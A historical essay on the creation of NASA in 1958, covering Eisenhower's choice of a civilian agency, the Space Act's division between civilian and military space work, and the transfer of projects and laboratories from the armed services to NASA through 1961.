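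Nixon then returned to his proposal, arguing that the military would be deterred from projects with no visible military value. Eisenhower had just given an example of this by judging a lunar probe on its use to national security and finding it inadequate. He still did not accept Nixon's argument, replying that Defense would inevitably be involved because it had all the hardware. But he left open the possibility of "a great Department of Space" some day.

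Over the next month Killian's staff and the bureau wrote the paper that Eisenhower would decide on. On 21 February Johnston suggested a compromise in which a presidential assistant for space and a small board of agency heads would immediately start running the existing programs, under an executive order, while planning a permanent agency. Killian and his colleagues preferred to go straight to the permanent agency. On 22 February the elder Finan, Killian and Rockefeller, who chaired the president's committee on government organization, agreed to recommend an agency built on NACA. Rockefeller had recently said in public that the military should manage the space program, but his committee approved the paper without substantial changes.

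The final version, *Organization for Civil Space Programs* (Killian, Brundage and Rockefeller, 1958), dated 5 March, recommended putting a strengthened and renamed NACA in charge of civilian space work, under a director appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The Defense Department would keep missiles, missile defense, military communications, reconnaissance satellites and other technology that met direct military needs. The memorandum justified civilian leadership partly by saying that space had "relatively limited military significance", at least for the foreseeable future. This was surprising from Killian, who had promoted a spy satellite to Eisenhower less than a month earlier. The phrase makes more sense if it applied only to the projects not already left with Defense.

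Killian presented the plan to Eisenhower the same day. The Eisenhower Foundation summarizes the record kept by the president's staff secretary. According to that record, *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency* (Goodpaster, 1958), the group rejected both a combined civilian and military program and one run entirely by the Pentagon. ARPA would oversee military space work, but Eisenhower said that scientific discovery in space should remain primarily civilian, even if the military later used the findings. He agreed that the new agency should report directly to him.

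Eisenhower also settled the argument about a governing board. Finan quotes him as saying that committees had "failed badly to give necessary control of activities, including control of money". Eisenhower told the bureau to draft a law by early April with Killian's help.

### When did Eisenhower make up his mind?

Finan dates Eisenhower's decision to 1957 but is inconsistent about the month. In one passage, he writes that Killian recommended a civilian agency by mid-December and that Eisenhower agreed but did not announce the decision. In his conclusion, he places the "pivotal decision" in November. Day thinks Eisenhower at first opposed a civilian agency and still saw no need for one on 4 February 1958.

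Who deserves credit for the choice of a civilian agency depends on when Eisenhower made it, which is disputed. If he decided on principle in 1957, the later papers only added details. If he decided in February or March 1958, Killian, Nixon, the bureau and perhaps Congress changed his mind.

Finan's evidence for the December date is a speech his father gave to the American Political Science Association in September 1959. The elder Finan knew the main participants and had no obvious reason to invent the story. But by his son's account, he joined the work only in late December, so he had not attended the meeting he described. Finan also cites a 1974 interview in which Killian suggested that Eisenhower had reached the same view independently.

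Finan also argues from Eisenhower's belief in civilian control of the military, but that belief was compatible with a single space program under the Pentagon. When Eisenhower told Congress in 1953 that there must be "clear and unchallenged civilian responsibility in the Defense Establishment", he was referring to the authority of civilian officials over the armed services within the Defense Department. ARPA satisfied that principle, since a business executive ran it for a civilian secretary of defense.

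The documents from the time support Day. Killian's memorandum of 30 December, written about two weeks after the supposed agreement, set out alternatives without making a final choice between a Defense laboratory and an outside agency. It would have been odd to write such a paper if the president had already chosen. Minnich's notes of 4 February are stronger evidence because they show Eisenhower giving reasons against a separate agency when one was directly proposed to him.

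Eisenhower met with Killian and Land about the spy satellite on 7 February. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) records that, before he placed the satellite under ARPA, he supposed it would be "part of the space program Dr. Killian is working on". This suggests that he had not yet separated the two programs in his mind, although it was a passing comment and could have other meanings.

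The two accounts may partly describe different decisions. On 4 February Eisenhower was willing to let civilian scientists direct the peaceful work as long as the Defense Department carried it out. He may have told Killian something similar in December, and the elder Finan could have remembered this as a decision for a civilian agency, though this is a guess. Eisenhower most likely decided on a separate agency between 4 February and 5 March 1958.

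Eisenhower's reasons are less clear. Day suggests that public opinion, which generally favored a civilian agency, may have had some influence. In late January a subcommittee led by Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, had also recommended one, so Eisenhower could expect Johnson's support. ARPA may also have made the decision easier. Once the Pentagon had a single office for its own space projects, creating a civilian agency no longer risked leaving the military program without an office to run it.

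### Did an open program shelter the spy satellites?

Some historians see a further motive behind the civilian program. Walter McDougall's 1985 history of the space age and R. Cargill Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (1995) connect Eisenhower's emphasis on peaceful science with his need to fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union. Kraemer, who cites both, makes the strongest claim about NASA, writing that the policy of enabling overflights "virtually assured" that non-military space work would go to a civilian agency.

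The argument for a civilian agency begins with the legal uncertainty that had led Eisenhower to want a scientific satellite first. Sputnik had crossed almost every country without a protest, which helped but did not create a legal rule. In February 1958 Johnston wrote that no body of international law yet covered the use of outer space. A country's rights above its territory seemed to him to depend on whether it could physically keep others out. The Soviet government might tolerate scientific satellites but object to ones carrying cameras, and it might one day be able to shoot them down.

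Each civilian satellite that flew over the Soviet Union without objection would make overflight more normal. If a civilian agency ran the most visible part of the program and published its findings, the United States could also defend the freedom of space as a principle of peaceful science. Spy satellites would benefit from the same principle without the United States having to mention them. If the Pentagon had launched every American satellite, other governments would have had reason to suspect all of them.

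The civilian agency's planners understood the value of cover, but they did not need NASA to hide the CORONA spy satellite because the Air Force's Discoverer project was its cover. On 7 February, Land told Eisenhower that the satellite must go ahead quietly, "under the cloak of other activities", and Eisenhower said that only a handful of people should know about it. Killian, who was also designing the civilian program, was present.

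The White House released the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Introduction to Outer Space* on 26 March 1958, with Eisenhower's endorsement. *Introduction to Outer Space* concentrated on what satellites and probes could discover, and it recommended a measured pace. It also gave defense and national prestige as reasons to go into space, dismissed most ideas for weapons there, and named communication and reconnaissance as the likely military uses. This emphasis supports the claim that the administration wanted people to see space as mainly scientific. Officials did conceal the actual reconnaissance project, but the pamphlet does not suggest that they were using science to hide the very idea of reconnaissance, since it told readers that satellites might one day photograph the ground.

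The best evidence for the historians' argument dates from that summer. The State Department's *Briefing Note for the 374th NSC Meeting* (1958) includes a recommendation on reconnaissance satellites that the Defense Department sent the National Security Council on 3 July. Defense did not expect a working satellite over the Soviet Union before March 1960 but wanted to begin planning eight test launches. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 374th NSC Meeting* (1958) shows that when the council then discussed the satellites, its draft space policy was among the papers.

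The National Security Council's finished policy, *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (NSC 5814/1), followed on 18 August 1958. It described reconnaissance satellites as critically important to national security and called for an urgent search for a political framework that would present their use in the most favorable light. The government was therefore deliberately trying to make the world more accepting of spy satellites, and it had a new civilian agency that could help.

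But NSC 5814/1 came more than five months after Eisenhower chose a civilian agency and three weeks after he signed the Space Act. It is good evidence of how officials hoped to use the peaceful image of American space work, but much weaker evidence of why they had created NASA. The memorandum of 5 March gives "public and foreign relations considerations" as a reason for civilian control but does not mention overflight. That omission may have been deliberate, since the subject was sensitive and Killian knew all about it, so it proves little either way about whether overflight influenced the decision.

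The meeting of 4 February is harder to reconcile with Kraemer's claim that the intelligence reasons for freedom of space virtually assured a civilian agency. At the meeting, Eisenhower argued for the Pentagon, and Nixon argued for a separate agency because of how it would look to the world. Eisenhower had cared about freedom of space since 1955 and understood the intelligence reasons for it better than almost anyone else in the room. If Kraemer were right, Eisenhower should have been among the first to want a civilian agency.

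## Where did the Space Act draw the line between civilian and military work?

Eisenhower chose a civilian agency on 5 March 1958 and wanted a bill ready by early April. The bill's drafters divided space work by purpose. They could hardly divide it by equipment, because NASA and the Pentagon would need the same rockets and launch pads and sometimes the same satellites. Under the Space Act, a civilian agency directs American work in space unless that work is mainly for defense, and the president settles doubtful cases.

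### The purpose test

NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958) reproduces the law as Eisenhower signed it on 29 July. Section 102(b) makes a civilian agency responsible for aeronautical and space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" national defense, military operations or weapons development. The Department of Defense directs these exceptions, which include the research and development "necessary to make effective provision for" the country's defense. The president decides which of the two agencies is responsible for an activity.

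An activity is "peculiar to" the military if nobody else has a use for it, as with a weapon for destroying satellites. Few space projects have only one kind of use. "Primarily associated with" covers many more projects, because it lets the Pentagon keep a project with civilian uses as long as its main uses are military. But the Act gives no method for weighing one use against another.

The type of vehicle did not determine whether work was civilian or military. Section 103 defined "aeronautical and space vehicles" to include aircraft, missiles and satellites, with or without people aboard. Launching a missile with a test warhead for the Air Force would count as military work, while launching the same model with a scientific probe for NASA would count as civilian.

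Congress wrote the military's share as an exception, so any work outside it belongs to NASA. This should favor NASA in close cases, since a project with equal civilian and military uses is not "primarily" military. However, the Act does not require the president to reason this way.

Under section 102(a), the country's work in space should serve "peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind". "Peaceful" must mean something closer to "not aggressive" than to "non-military", because the next subsection gives the Pentagon responsibility for weapons and military operations. That meaning leaves room for a great deal of military work.

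The Act's civilian requirement also applies only to NASA's leaders. The Administrator and deputy must come from civilian life, but serving members of the armed forces can work at the agency on loan with the president's approval, and NASA can hire retired officers.

The Act does not mention the CIA or intelligence. Section 102(b) divides space activities between only NASA and the Defense Department, yet by July 1958 the CIA was already in charge of the CORONA spy satellite. Anyone who knew about CORONA could have classed it under "the defense of the United States", but the law had no category for a space program managed by the CIA.

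### How the wording changed between March and July

The Bureau of the Budget kept the Defense Department out of the group that drafted the bill. Killian later explained, in a passage Finan cites, that the Pentagon would have needed time to agree internally and would then have asked for drastic changes. On 26 March the bureau sent its draft to ten agencies and gave them until noon on the 31st to comment. At a 1992 workshop, Gerald Siegel, who had run the staff of the Senate's special committee on space, recalled that Lyndon Johnson called the result a bill written on a motorcycle going through the Pentagon (transcript in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, 1998).

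Quarles used those few days to ask again for a junior partner like NACA that would help with whatever projects the Pentagon was willing to hand over. The bureau refused because Eisenhower had already approved an independent agency. The bill went to Congress on 2 April.

The bureau's fifth draft, finished on 24 March, listed civilian "conduct and control" of space research as the last of seven policy objectives, and an activity had to contribute to only "one or more" of them. Under a literal reading, a military-run project would have met this standard if it added to human knowledge. By July civilian control had been taken off the list and made a requirement, which the Act states with "shall". Finan writes that the seven objectives survived "essentially intact", which is fair for the other six but overlooks the change to civilian control, the most important change made.

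The military exception changed too. The March draft excepted research that responded directly to military requirements, or that served purposes peculiar to or primarily associated with weapons systems or military operations. The final Act replaced the clause about requirements with "the defense of the United States" and a parenthetical phrase about research and development.

The Act probably gave the Pentagon more than the draft did, though this is not obvious, mainly because it made the department's right to do its own research indisputable. The armed services write their own requirements, so under the draft they might have claimed a piece of research by issuing a requirement for it. But much research begins before anyone has a requirement for it, and the final wording covers such work if it is needed for defense. "Defense" is also broader than weapons and operations, and more easily includes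 satellites used only for surveillance or warning.

Willis Shapley, who handled military space budgets at the bureau, told the 1992 workshop that Congress had spelled out the Defense Department's role in much more detail than the administration had. The administration preferred laws that left agencies flexible and regretted the extra detail, but it did little to resist. In Shapley's view, the original bill would have let the Defense Department do almost everything the final Act authorized. He also recalled that some supporters of a civilian agency denied or greatly underestimated how important space would become for defense.

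Shapley is probably right about what a sympathetic president could have allowed, but the new wording also gave the Pentagon a legal argument to use with NASA or an unsympathetic president.

On 29 April Quarles told the House committee that the law should define the agency's functions broadly, without a rigid line between it and the military and without "prohibitions on either agency". The bureau's officials also thought that precise divisions between such closely related programs were impossible. They expected a flexible law to protect NASA's independence, while Quarles may have expected it to help the Defense Department, which was larger and already had the rockets. The Senate staff disliked the vagueness. Siegel described the bill's language on the two jurisdictions as "always fuzzy, always worrisome".

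The House committee heard 48 witnesses over 17 days, beginning on 15 April, and Johnson's committee heard 20 over six days in May. According to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, the House passed its bill on 2 June, the Senate passed its own on 16 June, and Congress approved the final version on 16 July, although Finan gives 18 July. The main differences between the March draft and the final Act were these:

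| Subject | Bureau's draft, March 1958 | Act as signed, July 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian control | One of seven objectives | A rule of its own, section 102(b) |
| The military's share | Research responding to military requirements, or mainly for weapons or military operations | Activities mainly for weapons, military operations or defense, including the research that defense needs |
| Useful discoveries | Go to defense agencies | Go in both directions |
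| America's standing | Preserve and enhance the country's "prestige" as a leader | Preserve its "role" as a leader |
| Taking over other agencies' work | NASA decides and reports to Congress | The president decides, and from 1959 Congress can object |
| Contact with the Pentagon | Ordinary channels | A liaison committee set up by law |

Section 302 of the Space Act let the president transfer functions to NASA from any other department for four years, if they related mainly to NASA's duties. It gave him no power to move NASA's work to the Pentagon. Until the end of 1958, he only had to report a transfer to Congress. After that, Congress would have 60 days to stop a transfer by a resolution of both houses, an arrangement that the Justice Department thought might be unconstitutional.

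On 26 July Maurice Stans, the new budget director, advised Eisenhower to sign the Space Act, in a memorandum summarized in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Bureau of the Budget Recommends Eisenhower Approve Legislation Establishing NASA (1958)*. The Defense and State Departments had concerns about particular provisions but recommended approval.

### The Space Council and the liaison committee

Because the purpose test is so general, much depends on how the president applies it. Section 201(e) requires the president to survey all American space activities, develop a comprehensive program, assign responsibility for the major projects and resolve differences between departments, including over whether something counts as an aeronautical and space activity. The president can also let NASA and the Defense Department work on the same activity at the same time, even after giving one of them the main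 responsibility. This is in some tension with the Act's aim, in section 102(c)(8), of avoiding unnecessary duplication.

Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Council to advise the president on these duties. The president chaired it, and its other members were the secretaries of state and defense, the NASA administrator and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The president could add one more official and up to three private citizens with distinguished records.

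The Council came out of a long argument about how much power such a body should have. In March NACA's director, Hugh Dryden, and its chairman, James Doolittle, held up the administration's draft for several days because they wanted the agency's board to be able to give orders. The bureau insisted that the board should only advise. Johnson's committee then objected that the bill put nobody in charge of space policy for the government as a whole. Johnson wanted a strong board to take charge of it, and Eisenhower resisted.

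Glen Wilson, a junior member of the committee's staff, described at the 1992 workshop how Johnson bargained. The House had considered a joint House-Senate committee to oversee space, like the one for atomic energy, but dropped the idea. Johnson did not want one either, but he kept it in the Senate's bill so he would have something to give up. By Wilson's account, Johnson got a permanent Senate space committee of his own and the Council.

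Johnson and Eisenhower settled the main points in a private meeting on 7 July. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, whose summary draws on a White House memorandum, they agreed to model the group on the National Security Council, which advises the president but has no authority. The group would have eight members, at least three of them from outside the government, but the Act made three the maximum. Under the compromise, the president chaired the group, which had only an advisory role.

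The Civilian-Military Liaison Committee worked at a lower level. The bureau preferred ordinary channels and had left such a committee out of its bill. The elder Finan told Johnson's committee that settling the harder disputes was part of the president's "normal day-to-day work". But the House wanted to model NASA on the Atomic Energy Commission, with several commissioners in charge and a liaison committee to the Pentagon. The Senate and the administration defeated the proposal for a commission, but the liaison committee stayed in the bill.

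Under section 204, the president appointed the committee's chairman, who could be a serving military officer. The Defense Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each had at least one representative, and NASA had as many as those four combined. Through the committee, NASA and the Defense Department were to consult and keep each other "fully and currently informed" about their space activities. The committee could not assign a project or overrule anyone. If NASA's administrator and the secretary of defense could not agree, either could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final.

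The Defense Department did not want the committee either. It suggested removing the committee by a later amendment, because it expected liaison to work better without one. The committee proved to be of little use.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Look at the US Space Effort* (1959) compares the legislators to a man who builds a picture window facing a noisy street and then has to buy drapes to cover it. They had separated two programs that shared most of their technology, and then had to add coordinating bodies to reconnect them. The comparison is a little unfair, because even a single agency would have needed some way to decide whether soldiers or scientists got the next rocket, and the Act at least gave both sides the same right of appeal. But the coordinating bodies did not make the dividing line any clearer. In January 1960, Eisenhower asked Congress for amendments to clarify who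 was responsible for what and to streamline the organization (*Special Message to the Congress Recommending Amendments*).

### Openness and its limits

Section 203(a)(3) of the Act required NASA to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its activities and results, so NASA had to publish without waiting for requests. Section 303 gave the public access to information that the Administrator obtained or developed. These duties applied only to NASA, so the Act did not require the Defense Department to publish the results of its own space research.

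Section 303 makes exceptions for information that another federal law requires or allows NASA to withhold and for information "classified to protect the national security". The Act does not limit what officials may classify or set a date for releasing classified material. Section 303 covers information NASA obtains as well as information it produces, so the classification exception also protects secrets NASA receives from the military. The openness of NASA's work therefore depended partly on decisions in the Pentagon. Congress did protect its own access, since nothing in the Act authorizes the Administrator to withhold information from its authorized committees.

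Section 304 directs NASA's Administrator to set whatever security rules the national interest requires and allows investigations of employees and contractors. If an investigation raises doubts about someone's loyalty, the case goes to the Federal Bureau of Investigation. With the right clearance, NASA's staff can see secret nuclear data and exchange it with cleared people in the Defense Department. The Administrator can arm employees, and anyone who deliberately breaks NASA's rules for protecting its facilities and equipment can go to prison for up to a year. Much of this would have been normal for any agency that handled missiles in 1958, but it shows that Congress expected NASA to keep secrets.

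Section 305(i) goes further and makes NASA, a civilian agency, "a defense agency of the United States" for the purposes of one chapter of patent law. That chapter allows defense agencies to have inventions kept secret when publication might harm national security.

NASA also had to share its work with the military. One of the objectives in section 102(c) is to make discoveries with "military value or significance" available to defense agencies. The March draft had sent discoveries only in that direction, but in the final version defense agencies also tell NASA about discoveries that could be useful to it. They supply only "information as to" those discoveries, which might be no more than a description, whereas NASA makes its discoveries themselves available. This sharing is an objective and not a separate duty, and a given activity need not serve every objective on the list. Section 204 creates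 a firmer obligation by requiring the two sides to keep each other fully informed.

The military had better access to NASA's work than the public did, because classification could keep a discovery out of a scientific journal but was not grounds for withholding it from the Pentagon. The Act's drafters intended this, since they wanted a civilian program whose results the armed services could use. Nobody in the administration proposed to keep civilian knowledge from the military.

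The Act puts more conditions on international cooperation than on publication. Under section 205, NASA "may", under the president's guidance on foreign policy, work with other countries through agreements the president makes "with the advice and consent of the Senate". That is the procedure for treaties, which need a two-thirds vote. Very few joint experiments would have taken place if each had required a treaty. Eisenhower rejected this reading on the day he signed the Act. He read section 205 as allowing for treaties without ruling out less formal arrangements. He wrote in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Aeronautics and Space Act* (1958) that any other reading "would raise substantial constitutional questions".

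Section 206 comes closest to requiring a public account of military space work. Each January the president must send Congress a report on the space activities of every agency, including the Defense Department, and assess how well those activities met the Act's objectives. The report must leave out classified information unless the president has authorized its release.

### A weather satellite for farmers and bombers

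A weather satellite is a good test of section 102(b) because it is useful to almost everyone. ARPA already had one, Tiros, among its projects in 1958, but the military's interest went back further. Day describes an April 1951 RAND study on observing the weather from a satellite. Such a satellite could show the weather behind enemy lines, which was crucial for a bombing campaign. The same pictures could be used to warn farmers of storms. According to NASA, Johnson thought space could help farming communities like those in his home state of Texas.

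A weather satellite that served both military and civilian users would clearly not be peculiar to the military, so the question would be whether it was primarily associated with military operations or defense. The Air Force could argue that it had paid for the early studies and that its need was more urgent, since a bad forecast could ruin a mission. NASA could reply that far more people would use the pictures for farming, shipping and storm warnings. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Act does not specify whether the number of users, the urgency of the need or the origin of the idea should count most.

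The words in parentheses would also give the Air Force only a weak claim to weather research, even if defense needs it. They explain what "defense of the United States" includes, but the activity must still be peculiar to defense or primarily associated with it. If need were enough, the military could also claim work on better rocket engines and studies of the upper atmosphere, which would leave NASA with very little.

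Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an "activity." If the whole project is one activity, one agency gets all of it. If building the satellite, launching it and using its pictures are separate activities, NASA could own the satellite while the Air Force used its pictures to make forecasts for bombers. That seems sensible, but the Act neither requires nor forbids it.

NASA's claim to the weather satellite would also weaken once the satellite was no longer an experiment. Section 103's definition of "aeronautical and space activities" covers research on flight, the operation of space vehicles "for research purposes" and whatever else space exploration requires. A daily forecasting service does not fit easily under any of these, so the president might have to decide whether it met the definition before deciding who should run it.

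If a satellite's pictures would be useful to both farmers and the Air Force, the president could lawfully assign it to NASA or the Defense Department, or let each build one. If NASA ran the satellite, it would have to share the pictures with the public unless someone classified them, and the Air Force could use them too. If the Air Force ran it, the Act would not require anyone to release the pictures. A judgment about the satellite's main purpose would therefore also determine whether the public had a right to its data.

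In practice, officials went through ARPA's projects one at a time rather than waiting to apply the test. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, a memorandum that Killian received on 10 April 1958, four days before members of Congress introduced the bill, describes discussions about which projects should become civilian.

### What remains in Title 51

Most of these provisions are still law. In December 2010 Congress repealed much of the 1958 Act and restated many of its provisions in a new Title 51 of the United States Code, according to the notes to GovInfo's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1958). Section 20102(b) now contains the purpose test, with the phrase "peculiar to or primarily associated with" unchanged. Section 20102(a) still devotes space activities to peaceful purposes, but for the benefit of "all humankind" instead of "all mankind".

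The law now lists nine objectives. Popular Science's *Check Out The Document That Created NASA* (2013) quotes the newest, which is to preserve America's leading position in aeronautics and space through research related to manufacturing. Section 20112 requires NASA to spread information, and section 20131 gives the public a right of access, with some exceptions added later. The liaison committee no longer exists, but under section 20114 NASA and the Defense Department must still keep each other informed, and either can take a dispute to the president.

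## How were projects, people and laboratories divided between 1958 and 1961?

The Space Act left the president to decide who should run each space project. Eisenhower and his officials took about two years to do this, dealing with one project or laboratory at a time. Almost everything that crossed between the Pentagon and the civilian agency went to NASA:

| Project or laboratory | Owner before | Owner after | Date |
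|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight in a capsule (later Project Mercury) | Air Force, under ARPA | NASA | August 1958 |
| NACA's laboratories and about 8,000 staff | NACA | NASA | 1 October 1958 |
| Vanguard satellites | Navy, under ARPA | NASA | October 1958 |
| Study of an engine with a million pounds of thrust | Air Force | NASA | 1958 |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and its Explorer satellites | Army | NASA | 3 December 1958 |
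| Centaur upper stage | Air Force, under ARPA | NASA | 1 July 1959 |
| Tiros weather satellite | Army, under ARPA | NASA | Before its first flight in April 1960 |
| Saturn rocket | Army, under ARPA | NASA | Approved 2 November 1959 |
| Von Braun's rocket team | Army | NASA | March to July 1960 |
| Dyna-Soar piloted glider | Air Force | Air Force | No transfer |

According to *Birth of NASA*, the new agency received $117 million of the Defense Department's appropriations for space.

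Vanguard moved to NASA easily. The agency finished the program, retired the rocket's first stage and put the upper stages on the Air Force's Thor missile to make the Delta, one of NASA's most useful early launchers.

The Centaur project changed little when ARPA transferred it to NASA in July 1959. ARPA had ordered Centaur, a hydrogen-fueled upper stage, from the Air Force in August 1958. An upper stage is a smaller rocket that takes over when the booster below it has burned out. According to a chronology from a U.S. Congress hearing, the Air Force's project manager stayed in charge after the transfer and the contracts continued as before.

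### Who would put an American in orbit?

The Air Force started work on piloted orbital flight before Eisenhower had decided on a civilian agency. In Exploring the Unknown's *Advanced Hypersonic Research Aircraft* (1958), an order sent on 31 January, Air Force headquarters asked its development command to compare two approaches with NACA's help. The Air Force could build a simple capsule that did nothing but orbit, or wait for Dyna-Soar, which would also glide and maneuver in the atmosphere. Headquarters called an early flight vital to national prestige and wanted it "if at all possible before the Russians".

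The Air Force proposed a man-in-space program on 5 March, the same day Eisenhower chose a civilian agency. Its plan for the capsule became known as Man-in-Space-Soonest. The capsule would launch on an Atlas missile with no upper stage, and ARPA would provide the money.

That money became unavailable as the space bill moved through Congress. On 10 July Brigadier General Homer Boushey, at Air Force headquarters, warned the development command that the Bureau of the Budget wanted to put piloted flight in the civilian agency. ARPA suggested $50 million for fiscal 1959. Schriever's Ballistic Missile Division replied that so little would delay the first orbit until late 1961 or early 1962. In its sixth development plan, issued on 24 July, the division promised to put a man in orbit by June 1960 for $106.6 million, and Schriever asked for immediate approval.

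His officers spent that day and the next giving briefings in Washington. Roy Johnson, ARPA's director, turned them down. He explained that Eisenhower and his advisers saw no valid role for the military in human spaceflight, and that NACA was already planning its own capsule, at a cost of about $40 million for the year. Eisenhower signed the Space Act four days later. The Act did not specify who should fly people in space, so he had to decide that separately, and he gave the job to NASA in August.

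Day explains why the Air Force had a weak claim to human spaceflight. Its main argument for the flights had been medical research into how the human body reacts to space, and research was now NASA's job. Its other argument was prestige, but a civilian astronaut program would make better propaganda than a military one. The Air Force therefore needed a practical military task that required a person in orbit, and it had trouble finding one. Under the Act's purpose test, an activity with no clear military use could hardly be "primarily associated with" defense.

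Some of the Air Force's supporters still objected in April 1962, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Our Space Policy Evolved* complained that Mercury had been taken from "its parent service" and given to NASA "primarily for political reasons". This is partly fair, since prestige is a political reason. But NACA had its own capsule plan before the transfer, so the Air Force was at most a co-originator of the project. The Air Force also could not say what its astronauts would do, which weakens the complaint.

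NASA still needed the military's help. On 20 November 1958 Roy Johnson and T. Keith Glennan, NASA's first administrator, signed a short agreement on the project. Glennan would manage it and direct the technical work. ARPA would contribute $8 million for the first year, and NASA would pay for everything after that. The Defense Department promised support until the project had made enough orbital flights to meet its aims. A joint committee, chaired by a member of Glennan's staff, would advise him.

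The Air Force accepted this fairly calmly because it still had Dyna-Soar, a winged craft with a cockpit, which interested its pilots far more than a capsule did. An agreement of May 1958 had made Dyna-Soar a joint project with NACA, but the Air Force paid for it and had overall technical control. The United States therefore still had two programs for sending people into space, though only NASA's had a clear purpose.

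### Why the Army gave up one laboratory and fought for another

NASA inherited strong aeronautics laboratories from NACA but had little experience building satellites or large rockets. The Army had expertise in both, with satellites at JPL in California and rockets at von Braun's agency in Huntsville. Glennan wanted to transfer both organizations to NASA.

The Army gave up JPL with little resistance because JPL was mainly a research center, and the Army could keep using its research whoever ran the laboratory. The agreement of 3 December 1958, reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*, gave NASA general management of JPL but let the laboratory continue the Army's military projects through 1959, including development of the Sergeant missile, secure communications and "special intelligence investigations". Both sides expected most of this work to end by then and allowed for extensions if it did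 not.

The Army had several reasons to keep von Braun's agency at Huntsville. The Army had pioneered long-range missiles after the war, and the agency was all that remained of that work. It was also a large development organization, and if it went to NASA, the Army would lose its engineers and its large budget. Army leaders also worried that Saturn, the huge booster that von Braun's team had begun for ARPA, might end up with the Air Force.

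The Army kept the agency but offered its services to NASA. Under a second agreement, dated 3 December, NASA could place orders directly with the Army's missile command, pay for them and station a small staff in Huntsville to follow the work. NASA would also control public information about its own projects. But the commanding general would schedule NASA's work alongside the Army's and warn both sides if the two conflicted. The agreement recorded the Defense Department's view that keeping the Huntsville organization strong was essential to defense.

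Day writes that NASA also acquired the Redstone program that day, but the agreement contains no such transfer. It made the Army a contractor to NASA, the reverse of the relationship Quarles had wanted in early 1958. Eisenhower disliked this gradual approach but let Glennan work it out with the Army.

The arrangement lasted less than a year. In September 1959, McElroy gave military boosters to the Air Force, and Saturn was supposed to be among them. The Army had feared this decision, which left von Braun's team with no future in the Army because it was about to lose its largest project. The decision also forced the Pentagon to consider whether the armed services needed Saturn at all.

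In *Memorandum From Gates and Glennan to Eisenhower*, dated 21 October 1959, Glennan and Thomas Gates, the acting secretary of defense, told the president that the country needed at least one "super booster" and that one agency should be responsible for it. They saw a definite civilian need for it, for both crewed and uncrewed flights, but "no clear military requirement". They therefore recommended that NASA have sole responsibility for new boosters of very high thrust and take over von Braun's division to build them. Eisenhower approved the plan on 2 November.

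Gates and Glennan had in effect asked whether the armed services had a requirement for Saturn. This question was closer to the wording of the March 1958 draft of the Space Act than to the Act itself, which had dropped the clause about military requirements. The question worked well for Saturn because the answer was clear. Judging Saturn by its technology would have been much harder, since the same booster can lift a spacecraft or a weapon.

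Gates and Glennan allowed for the military to change its mind, because they thought there was "a real possibility" that future weapons would need such a booster. NASA would keep the Defense Department thoroughly informed and respond to its specific requirements. The Pentagon could also pay NASA to finish military projects already under way at Huntsville, or to take on new ones. Both agencies would continue to develop smaller launchers from existing missiles, so the agreement did not give NASA control of rockets in general.

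The people moved between March and July 1960. Day lists 150 German scientists and engineers, 3,900 personnel from the Army agency and 2,500 missile and satellite technicians. If these groups did not overlap, about 6,500 people changed employers, while NASA had started with about 8,000. The Army handed over the necessary buildings and equipment without charge and no longer had a large role in space.

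The newcomers changed how NASA worked. The Army had traditionally designed and built much of its equipment in its own arsenals, while the Air Force relied more on private contractors, with officers in overall charge. NASA acquired the Army's methods along with its laboratories, and learned the Air Force's from managers it hired away from that service. Day thinks the transfer's larger drawback, which worried almost nobody at the time, was that NASA and the Air Force now had separate organizations for developing large rockets and would duplicate each other's work for years. Eisenhower had hoped to avoid such duplication when he argued against a separate agency in February 1958.

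NASA still depended on military rockets, launch pads and tracking stations for most launches. On 12 November 1959 NASA and the Defense Department agreed on how NASA would pay for this support. NASA would cover the direct cost of whatever it ordered, such as the price of a missile on an Air Force contract. The Defense Department would normally absorb its own costs of placing and supervising the contract, and neither agency would charge the other rent for government facilities. If a project served both agencies, the supplier would bear a share of the cost in proportion to its own interest. The terms were generous to NASA, since the Defense Department supplied far more than it received.

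### Two sets of weather satellites

NASA inherited the Tiros weather satellite project from the Army and launched the first satellite in April 1960. The experimental satellite fitted easily into a civilian research agency, but there was a dispute over the regular weather service that should follow it.

NASA and the Defense Department began discussing an operational weather satellite system in October 1960. In December General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's bombers, said he was interested in having the Air Force control it. He wanted weather data for his own forces and for reconnaissance flights. Spy satellites carried a limited amount of film, which was wasted on pictures of clouds.

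After several months of talks, the Air Force withdrew and started its own secret weather satellite program within the NRO. Nobody had to decide whether weather observation was mainly civilian or military, because each side now had its own system.

In Day's view, the duplication helped civilian forecasters because the military was willing to share its technology. NASA agreed in January 1962 to develop an operational satellite with the Weather Bureau, the government's civilian forecasting service, but the two quarreled and the bureau pulled out in September 1963. The bureau then asked the Air Force for access to the secret system, and a later Tiros satellite used the Air Force's design. Day was writing in 1996, when most of the story was still classified, so his account may be incomplete.

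### Agena B and Vega

Running two programs could also waste money, especially if one side did not know what the other was building. The clearest early example involved rocket upper stages.

On 15 December 1958, officials from NASA and the military met to compare the launch vehicles they were planning. NASA described Vega, which would add two stages to the Atlas missile. The lower stage would burn kerosene and liquid oxygen and produce 33,000 pounds of thrust. The upper stage would have a JPL engine that produced 6,000 pounds of thrust and could restart in space. Officers from Schriever's division, speaking for ARPA, described their own upper stages. They did not mention the Agena B upper stage, which the Air Force was considering for the CORONA and Samos spy satellites, among other uses.

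On 16 January 1959, the division ordered the aircraft company Lockheed to begin studies and tests for a restartable stage. On 27 January, NASA put Vega at the head of its list of new upper stages for the national space program. NASA signed contracts for Vega in March and May. The Air Force worked out the details of Agena B with Lockheed in April and authorized full development in June, still without notifying NASA.

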